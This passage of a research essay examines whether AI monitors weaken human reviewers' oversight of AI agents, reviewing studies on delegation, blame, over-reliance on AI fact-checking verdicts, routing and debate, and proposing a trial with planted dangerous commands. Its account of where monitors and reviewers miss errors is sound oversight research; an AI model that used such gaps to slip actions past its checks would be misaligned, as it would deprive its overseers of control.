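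These results apply only partly to reviewers, because sharing a safety check differs from delegating a task. The die-roller wants the dishonest result, profits from it and starts the machine, whereas a reviewer doesn't want the harm, gains only a little time by not looking, and judges an action that the agent proposed. A die-roller can think "I never told it to lie", while a reviewer can think "the monitor would have caught it". More explicit instructions would remove the die-roller's excuse but not the reviewer's.

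When developers choose an agent's permissions, they do delegate in the way the die-roll participants did. A developer who would refuse to delete a database without a backup may still choose a setting described as "fewer interruptions" that allows the agent to do it. If Köbis and colleagues are right about moral cost, the developer would choose more carefully from a list of the specific actions each setting permits.

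Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people more prosocial in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. Safety work resembles that game more than die-rolling, because an accident usually hurts everyone involved. The paper also describes an experiment in which people picked human agents who would donate the least on their behalf, so people were already passing selfish choices to others before they could delegate to AI.

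### Blame without control

A person can be held accountable for something they barely influenced. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The control room did not show the amount of water directly, so they had to infer it from a misleading reading. Managers had also tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Press coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people,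 likewise focused on the pilots' confusion, although ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type on other planes.

The case closest to AI review is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the built-in automatic braking. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. The driver was not powerless, since video showed them looking down shortly before the impact, but a driver who fails to watch can still receive more than their share of the blame.

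Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public. A developer who clicked "approve" on a destructive command would be easier to blame, because the command was on the screen and the log would record the click.

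Blame without control could make a reviewer feel more ownership of safety or less. Pierce and colleagues give reasons for both. They expect people who are responsible for something to put energy and care into it until it feels like theirs, as a mentor does with a protégé. But they expect this feeling of ownership to depend on control. A reviewer who takes the blame for whatever the classifier misses has a strong reason to care how well it works, but may have no way to improve it.

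Such a reviewer might protect themselves by rejecting every unusual command, recording each warning they gave and asking for written instructions. This could look like strong safety motivation. A reviewer who felt ownership would probably try to fix the underlying problem, even if nobody would blame them for it. Blame without control therefore seems more likely to produce anxiety and felt responsibility than ownership. This is a guess, because Elish studied accidents and how people talked about them, not what operators felt.

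### When the monitor also watches the reviewer

Individual feedback reduced loafing in the experiments on shared checking, so a company may be tempted to use the AI monitor to score its reviewers as well as its agents. That could reduce the reviewers' autonomy, which ownership is supposed to depend on. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared how people react when an AI or a person monitors and evaluates them.

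In an experiment by Schlund and Zitek, 157 students met on Zoom to invent themes for an amusement park. Some believed an AI was watching them, and the rest believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, a message told them they weren't producing enough ideas. They then worked alone on another set of ideas. Students who believed an AI was watching criticised the surveillance more and performed worse. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people, making the two kinds of surveillance more alike. The results were similar, and the people under AI surveillance also felt less autonomous.

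Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect an algorithm to ignore context. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on one strange command might worry that an AI would record only that they worked slowly that day, while a human supervisor could ask what was strange about the command.

In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. AI surveillance reduced their sense of autonomy less, and they were less inclined to resist it, when the monitoring was described as a way to help workers develop rather than to evaluate them. A company could apply this by privately showing reviewers the errors they missed and keeping the scores out of pay decisions. It is uncertain whether private feedback would still reduce loafing, because some people may try harder because the score has consequences. Imagining a job for a few minutes is also weak evidence of how people respond to years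 of monitoring, and employees may stop believing the description once a manager uses the data against somebody.

An AI monitor that watches only the agent could still affect a reviewer's autonomy. *The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026) reviews 41 sources on software that manages people, and distinguishes freedom over when to work, how to work and what to decide. A classifier that handles most commands may give a developer more freedom over their time but leave them fewer decisions. According to an older theory of job design that Lu draws on, autonomy makes people feel responsible for their results. A reviewer could therefore like the extra flexibility but feel less responsible. A survey that measured only "autonomy" in general might show no change.

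### Three months of checking a learning assistant

Researchers have only recently begun to study oversight as a job that people do for months. Faas and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, enough self-control to do it (which someone exhausted or drunk would lack), and the intention to do the job properly. The last condition is the closest to safety motivation.

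The researchers asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Afterwards they said they wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other people doing the same job.

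Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas in real work in a follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course, where an AI assistant helped the 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and say how it should have behaved. The researchers sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave out questionnaires four times.

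In the first meetings, the tutors seemed to see a point in improving the assistant, but they brought up the oversight task less and less over time. At the six-week workshop they called it tiring, boring and tedious. One said correcting the assistant's mistakes could feel like "a dopamine hit", but most didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. Between weeks five and nine, only one tutor clearly came to feel more competent at the task and some felt less competent, although people usually feel more competent with practice.

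In week nine, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions using what the tutors had said so far, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less. By the end, all but one of the tutors felt more competent than before the changes. They liked being able to choose conversations and said that sharing them created a sense of community. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback mattered.

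Some questionnaire answers went the other way. All but one of the tutors rated the task as sociable as before or less so, perhaps because sharing conversations made them notice how little contact the job offered. They also found the workload slightly harder to bear, though that may be because it was the end of term.

The tutors chose when to work and largely how to judge the conversations, but they lacked control over the result. This was because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it change the assistant, and the assistant's instructions changed only once. In terms of the theory of ownership, the tutors invested effort in something they could hardly shape, and their freedom over the method did not make up for that. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't solve this problem, because the organisation has to connect what overseers report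 with what the system does next.

Several of the tutors said they valued the task for what it taught them, for instance about how the assistant answered students. That could make an oversight job more rewarding, but Faas and colleagues warn that someone who learns from the assistant what a good answer looks like has less basis for noticing when its answers are bad.

The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it can't show how common any of this is. It had no comparison group and did not count how many bad answers the tutors missed. The tutors lost interest within weeks without any AI monitor, which is a useful warning against assuming that AI causes such a decline. If the university had introduced a monitor in the fourth week, the same decline might have looked like an effect of the monitor.

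The tutors also could not agree on what they were checking for. At first they treated this as a matter of opinion, but by the end they were asking for a common standard, after one of them noticed calling something a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody with authority, such as the teaching team, has to decide how the assistant should behave. Moral buy-in depends on this because people cannot accept an aim as binding before they know what it is. If the teaching team had written down how much help the assistant should give, the tutors would have had a standard to accept or reject.

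## Human raters and AI assistants in scalable oversight

AI companies employ raters to judge their models' answers, as the statistics tutors did with their learning assistant, but on a much larger scale. The companies use these judgments to train and test the models. If raters often make the same mistake, a model can learn it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's response to this problem, amplified oversight. This is another name for scalable oversight, and it gives the rater the help of an AI that judges the same material.

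### Assistance and routing

One way to combine human and AI judgment is to give the rater an AI assistant. For each item, such as a sentence from a chatbot's answer, the assistant might prepare a list of possible flaws, some sources or a proposed verdict. The rater sees this material and then decides. An early example was CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that pointed out bugs in computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

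Routing divides the items between the AI and people. The AI rates every item and gives each rating a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the rating stands and nobody looks at the item. Otherwise the item goes to a person, whose rating replaces the AI's. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

(1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × *H*

where *r* is the share of items that go to people, *A* is the AI's accuracy on the items it keeps and *H* is people's accuracy on the items they receive. Routing improves on the AI alone only if people beat the AI on the items they receive. They can be worse than the AI overall.

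A company can also use both methods, by routing the doubtful items to people and giving those people an assistant.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both methods on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

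The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that the researchers had trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed became its confidence score. If 31 of 50 usable runs agreed, the score was 0.62. The scores were a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

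In the first round, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People, average individual rating | 75.1% | 478 |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| Routing, with unaided people | 89.3% | 205 |
| Routing, with people who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

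With a threshold of 0.62, 280 sentences went to people, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. That difference of about 30 sentences accounts for the whole gain in overall accuracy, from 87.7% to 89.3%. People were also less accurate on these sentences than on the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably makes routing look slightly better than it would on new material. The further gain from evidence is less certain because the unaided ratings came from the first round, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to people who had already practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised the later scores.

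### Which displays caused over-reliance

Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, each with about 72 people, to find out what an assistant should show. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. For some of the groups, the table gives the average accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What the rater saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
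|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45%, as the other two figures imply | 69.8% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Only the quotations significantly improved raters' performance overall. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than unaided people. Raters also relied too much on the AI when the display added a confidence score, and when it showed only the overall verdict and the score. A verdict alone also seemed to mislead raters, though not by enough to rule out chance.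 All the displays warned that the material could be misleading, but this did not prevent over-reliance.

Routing makes a persuasive explanation more dangerous. The AI's verdict was wrong on about one in eight of all 1,918 sentences, but on about four in ten of the 280 routed to people. A display that helps on ordinary cases can therefore do harm on the cases that reach people.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that may explain part of this. It models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw on some of the same evidence. Suppose a rater starts out undecided and finds a web page that makes a sentence four times as likely to be accurate as inaccurate. The rater should then be 80% sure that it is accurate. If the AI says "accurate" because it read the same page, its verdict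 adds nothing. A rater who counts the verdict as a second, equally strong piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure.

In their model, the AI's advice always helps when the person and the AI share little evidence. With more overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and with a lot of overlap, an assisted person is never the best choice. Showing raters the AI's quotations without its verdict might make them less likely to count the same evidence twice, because they can see that the AI found the page they have already read. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

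Raters spent longer on each sentence with every kind of assistance than without any, which suggests that a lack of effort does not fully explain their over-reliance. Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus slowed raters down further and made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without a bonus), although their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still repeated its mistakes.

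This suggests that over-reliance came at least partly from misplaced trust, not just a wish to save effort. The evidence is not conclusive, because 80% was well above the average score on the doubtful sentences and many raters may have had no realistic chance of the bonus. The targeted bonus that did reduce over-reliance in Holstein and colleagues' experiment also indicated where to be suspicious.

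### Why the help stopped helping

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Unaided individuals got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the doubtful sentences to unaided people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, practically the same as the 90.5% achieved when people saw the AI's evidence. The display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now lowered accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. People who saw it got 70.0% right, compared with 74.1% for unaided people.

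A likely reason is that the evidence had made up for beginners' weak research. Someone who has checked a hundred sentences knows what to search for and which websites to trust, and so gains less when the AI finds the sources. Practised raters also have more accuracy to lose by deferring to the AI. Someone who copied the AI on the doubtful sentences would have scored 60.5%, about seven points below the average unaided rater in the earlier experiments but nearly 14 points below the average in this one.

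However, the researchers did not track the same individuals from round to round. Weaker raters may have dropped out, and some of those who stayed had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The result is still a good reason to test an assistant again as its users improve, but it can't show whether working with the assistant sped up or slowed the raters' learning.

### Debate before a human judge

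Debate is meant to prevent over-reliance by giving the judge an argument for each side. Jain and colleagues tested a version in which raters saw two of the AI's outputs supporting opposite verdicts. It prevented over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the AI was right. Raters had twice as much to read as with any other display, and they may have ignored most of it. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

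Fuller debates have worked better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. After giving a first answer, each judge went through three rounds of argument and could ask questions. Some sessions had two AI debaters and others had a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it, which was wrong about half the time.

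Judges ended up right in 70.1% of the debates and 60.0% of the sessions with an adviser. The adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 75% of the sessions where the adviser argued for it, but judges who started out right kept their answer in only 49% of the sessions where the adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in sessions with an adviser (22.9%).

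In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment on less familiar subjects. They tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while the accuracy of those with a single adviser barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the judges who read debates happened to start ten points lower and finished only nine points higher than the others, so the advantage of debate is less certain than their improvement suggests.

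Both experiments compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time. Real assistants should be right more often, so the results are stronger evidence that debate protects people from a misleading AI than that it helps them more than a good assistant would.

In Carro and colleagues' data, judges also seemed to have some idea of when to doubt themselves. Judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. A company could therefore ask for a second opinion whenever a judge was unsure. Combining independent votes, with more weight for confident judges, produced 65.3% accuracy, the highest of any method the researchers tried with people. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

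In Carro and colleagues' study, each judge read only one debate. A rater who had to read forty a day might start skimming, as Jain and colleagues suspect their own raters did.

### What routing does to the reviewer

Routing changes what a reviewer sees, even if the reviewer has no assistant. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on 12% of all sentences but on 40% of the doubtful ones that routing would send to a person. Reviewers should find it easier to stay attentive when errors are that common, and each check is more likely to be worth the effort. Routing also keeps away the confident predictions that made people try less hard in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, although the reduced effort did little harm to the quality of people's own judgments. Jain and colleagues did not compare how carefully people checked routed and unrouted sentences, so it is still an inference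 that routing makes reviewers more attentive.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 198 people looked at 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and judged whether each contained an animal. An AI had been too uncertain to classify any of these photographs, but participants were told this for only half of them. They were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had passed the photograph on, and 58.4% when told nothing about the AI's output. Since the AI had been uncertain about every photograph, being told so must have caused the difference.

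Bondi and colleagues think that participants expected those photographs to be difficult and concentrated harder. This explanation is speculative because they did not record how long people took, but it would mean that a simple label can increase effort. Showing the AI's guess undid the benefit. Participants who saw a wrong guess without knowing that the AI was unsure were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

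Under routing, reviewers see only the cases where the AI is unsure. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors in the DeepMind study, about 125 were in sentences it was confident about, which routing would keep from reviewers. Those 125 would make up three quarters of the errors that remained under the best arrangement. Reviewers who never see the AI's confident mistakes can't learn about them, and would be badly placed to notice if the confidence scores that routing depends on had stopped being reliable. Reviewers seem likely to lose this wider understanding of the AI, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

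Routing might also make reviewers feel that they are there only to handle what the AI can't. That could reduce their sense of ownership, since they would neither choose the cases nor see how the whole system performs. A study by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), *The Effect of AI Delegation on Human Task Performance and Task Satisfaction*, gives a reason to doubt that people necessarily react this way. In it, 196 people identified objects in distorted photographs. Some received photographs at random, and others received those that an AI had passed on because it predicted that people would do better on them.

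| | Knew the AI had chosen the photographs | Did not know | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs identified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Belief in their own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

People who received photographs selected by the AI were more satisfied and more confident in their ability, whether or not they knew that an AI had chosen them. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the photographs themselves, which were easier than average for people. In the DeepMind study, the routed sentences were harder than average, so the same arrangement might leave those raters feeling less capable. Participants in the photograph study also worked for only about ten minutes, too short a time to start feeling that they were just doing the AI's leftover work. Satisfaction with a task is also different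 from safety motivation, although someone who feels capable is probably more willing to make an effort.

Managers may not give much weight to reviewers' feelings when deciding who does the checking. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that AI will take over work people enjoy and leave them to monitor its output. They asked 800 people to act as managers and assign tasks to either an AI or a human worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the task. Participants were willing to give up some accuracy for the worker's sake, but less so when the stakes were higher. About three points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy in low-stakes projects, compared with about six in high-stakes projects. If real managers think the same way, they will be most willing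 to give people unpleasant checking work when safety depends on it and people still do it better than AI.

The share of work left for people may also shrink. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking system. The best design would still send some cases to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI.

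### What these studies leave out

Studies of raters and judges measure accuracy and reliance, but seldom effort, and almost never motivation, ownership or voluntary reporting. The time records in the DeepMind study and Agarwal and colleagues' findings on effort are partial exceptions, and the photograph study measured satisfaction and confidence. None of these studies shows whether raters came to see safety as less their own concern.

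Asking raters how engaged they feel would not fill this gap. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI reported more engagement (a correlation of 0.62) and more confidence in what they produced (0.68), but their work was no more valid or complete. The study covered ordinary work with AI, not oversight, but a rater who trusts an assistant too much could plausibly also report high engagement.

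Jain and colleagues came close to collecting more useful evidence. Their instructions explained why fact-checking AI matters, hoping to appeal to raters' intrinsic motivation, but they did not measure whether this worked. Raters with an assistant also had an optional box for comments about it. A rater who used the box to report that the assistant kept citing the same unreliable website would have been doing the kind of voluntary safety work that monitors might discourage. The researchers do not report how many raters left comments, or whether they wrote less over time.

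## How the effect could be measured

Nobody seems to have published a trial that gives some reviewers an AI monitor and others none, follows them all for months, and measures detection and motivation separately. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* finds that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real work. A large software company, or several together, could run such a trial with existing tools.

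### Three groups over nine months

Suppose that each reviewer approves or blocks about 400 commands a week from coding agents. The organiser assigns reviewers at random to three groups:

- The control group works without a monitor.
- The hidden-verdict group knows that a monitor checks every command after the reviewer does, but never sees its verdicts.
- The visible-verdict group sees the monitor's verdict beside each command before deciding.

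In both monitored groups, a command runs only if the reviewer and the monitor both approve it, and reviewers know this. Reviewers in every group see all the commands, including those the monitor would block. If the monitor removed those first, the monitored groups would see fewer dangerous commands, and that rarity alone could make reviewers miss a larger share of them. Because reviewers see every command, the trial does not cover arrangements like Claude Code's auto mode, where people see few of the commands, and testing those would need a fourth group.

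For the first four weeks nobody has a monitor, which gives a baseline. The monitor then runs for 24 weeks in the two monitored groups. After that, the company switches it off for the final eight weeks.

The closest model for a trial of this length is *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), a study of 41 airport security officers who searched X-ray images of cabin baggage over 18 weeks. One group could work for up to 60 minutes at a stretch, while a control group kept to the European limit of 20 minutes. As the study went on, officers in both groups sent more bags for a manual search and took longer over each image. Without the control group, both changes would have looked like effects of the longer sessions.

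After the airport study ended, the researchers excluded officers who had completed fewer than eight sessions. If people who dislike working beside a monitor move to other jobs, excluding them would hide part of the effect. The organiser should instead analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, as far as the records allow.

Each premise of the erosion argument needs its own comparison.

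| Premise | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers believe that the monitor catches most problems | Their estimate of how many dangerous commands in 100 it would catch, and its real catch rate | High estimates |
| They therefore check less well | Hidden-verdict group with control group, for the effect of knowing about the monitor; visible-verdict group with hidden-verdict group, for the effect of seeing its verdicts | Lower detection of errors that the monitor misses |
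| The drop reflects weaker motivation or ownership | Monitored groups with control group on voluntary acts, questionnaire answers and detection after the monitor has gone | Declines that outlast the monitor and extend to work it never covered |
| The loss outweighs what the monitor adds | Harm that gets past reviewer and monitor together, and harm that gets past the control group | More harm in the monitored groups |

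The second premise can hold while the fourth fails. Suppose that control reviewers, who work without a monitor, catch 84% of dangerous commands and let 16% through. The monitor catches 89%, and the reviewers who work with it catch only 66% of the commands it misses, so 3.7% get through (34% of 11%). If those reviewers had stayed as careful as the control group, only 1.8% would have got through. Their reduced care roughly doubles the share of dangerous commands that get through, but the system is still much safer than the control reviewers alone, unless the extra misses are unusually severe.

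Withdrawing the monitor would help test the third premise. Reviewers who had slackened only because a second check made their own seem pointless should return to the control group's level almost at once. A gap that lasts for weeks would point to lost habits, skill or motivation. The company should announce the end date and the reason at the start. Otherwise reviewers may take the withdrawal as a sign that management no longer cares, as hospital staff may have done when their hand-washing badges were removed. Reviewers who know the monitor is temporary may adapt to it less, but that seems the smaller problem.

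### Planted errors

The main outcome is how many planted dangerous commands reviewers catch when the monitor has missed them, because the reviewer is then the only protection. Before the trial, the organiser runs the monitor over a pool of invented dangerous commands and sorts them into those it catches and those it misses. In every four-week period, each reviewer then receives about 1,600 items, ten of which are planted: one dangerous command that the monitor misses, four that it catches, and five harmless commands that look dangerous.

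The four dangers that the monitor catches are included to keep reviewers believing that it works well. A reviewer who kept finding dangers that the monitor had missed would soon conclude that it was poor, and the trial would then have changed the belief it was meant to study.

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer whose detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of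 passing a covert test.

However, officers found planted items more often than real ones, so a 90% score on planted images does not mean that an officer would catch 90% of real threats. This matters less in a trial, which compares groups that face the same planted errors.

Planted errors can also look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had security officers rate X-ray images with planted threats, and Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic. In AI review, a planted command would look fake if it had nothing to do with the agent's task. A better planted error would widen a command the agent really proposed, so that a routine clean-up, for example, also deletes the neighbouring folder. Reviewers outside the trial could then try to tell planted errors from real ones, and the organiser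 could rewrite any planted errors they recognise.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted commands that are repeated. Detection of planted images at the European airport rose over four years, but the researchers could not tell whether officers had improved or simply recognized the images. Each reviewer should see a given planted command only once, and colleagues should receive different versions.

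Choosing how often to plant errors is harder, because planting them changes what reviewers expect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

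Evans and colleagues think weak motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists should have cared more about what seemed to be real patients than about a laboratory exercise. A trial that planted errors as often as that laboratory session did might eliminate the inattention it was meant to measure. At the European airport, the software altered 2.9% of bags, partly to keep officers expecting threats. The trial has to measure attention without raising it, so only about 0.3% of its commands are planted dangers.

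For the same reason, reviewers should not learn their results during the trial. Airport systems tell officers immediately whether they have found or missed a planted image (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). This feedback makes sense for training, but in the trial it would act as a treatment.

### Keeping the trial safe and fair

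A planted command must never run, so the system should replace it with a harmless one whatever the reviewer decides. Someone on the security desk needs a list of the planted errors so that reporting one does not set off a real emergency. The company should also keep approvals of planted commands out of any data it uses to train agents.

The control group is risky because no later check catches what its reviewers miss. It should work only on systems with tested backups, and an independent board should be able to halt the trial. The airport study offers a precedent for such safeguards. The national aviation authority allowed it on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was in danger. Officers also rescreened every bag with a planted image. In the hospital study, the planted patients had invented names, and the researchers kept their results out of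 the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test when they tried to file a final abnormal report.

Reviewers should give written consent, knowing that planted errors will appear but not when. All 14 radiologists in the hospital study had consented, and none reported recognising a planted case. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful. Because all three groups will know, this should not favour any of them, but it could shrink the differences between them.

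Managers should not see individual scores, because the scores would probably be too unreliable to justify disciplining anyone. Buser and colleagues found that an officer needed to see roughly 100 planted images before scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between officers reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. If reviewers differ from each other as little as those officers did, scores based on nine planted errors per reviewer would have a reliability of about 0.17, so most of the variation would be chance.

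### Worse at recognising danger, or slower to object

A lower catch rate can mean two things, which is why the trial includes harmless look-alikes. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they seem to justify stepping in. Sensitivity measures how well the person separates dangerous commands from harmless ones:

*d*′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

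The criterion measures how much evidence the person wants before flagging a command:

*c* = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A higher *c* means greater reluctance to flag anything. Here are invented results for two of the groups.

| | Control group | Visible-verdict group |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked (hits) | 84% | 66% |
| Harmless commands blocked (false alarms) | 10% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 2.28 | 2.06 |
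| Criterion (*c*) | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The 18-point fall in hits mostly reflects a greater reluctance to block commands among the reviewers working alongside the monitor, rather than a loss of vigilance. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, has barely changed. If only their criterion for blocking had changed, they would have blocked 70% of the dangerous commands, so that shift accounts for about 14 of the 18 points.

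Neither measure shows why a reviewer's performance changed. A reviewer may raise the criterion because a monitor will check the doubtful cases anyway, because a manager complains about delays, or because the reviewer cares less about preventing harm. Sensitivity may fall because the reviewer is tired or has chosen to read less carefully.

False alarms are hard to measure from ordinary records. At the European airport, officers rejected many bags for valid reasons other than weapons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, so rejecting a bag without a planted image was not necessarily a mistake. Developers likewise block commands because they want the job done differently. If the organiser has checked in advance that an item is harmless, blocking it as dangerous is clearly a false alarm.

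### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose that each reviewer sees one planted error and that the true hit rates in two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*. The number of reviewers needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size when it does exist (the power). For a fall from 84% to 66%, the formula gives 90 reviewers per group.

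Comparing all three groups with each other takes three tests, and each could produce a false positive by chance. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold for each comparison raises the number of reviewers needed to about 120 per group. If a fifth of the reviewers leave during the trial, the organiser has to recruit 150 per group, or 450 in all. Detecting a fall half as large, from 84% to 75%, takes about 315 per group even without the correction.

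Using several planted errors per person reduces the number. With *m* errors each, the requirement becomes

90 × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*

where *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results on different errors. The airport's reliability figures imply a *ρ* of only about 0.02, perhaps because its officers had all passed the same selection and training. Over the six monitored periods, each reviewer receives six dangers that the monitor misses. At the airport's value of *ρ*, 17 reviewers per group would then be enough, and at a more cautious 0.2 the number is 30. A smaller company could therefore run the trial, but only by averaging over the whole 24 weeks. With 90 or more per group, each four-week period is a test of its own, which can show whether an effect grows.

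Assigning whole teams to the same condition would stop control reviewers from hearing about the monitor from teammates who have it. The study would also need more people, because members of a team resemble each other. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, it would need 45% more.

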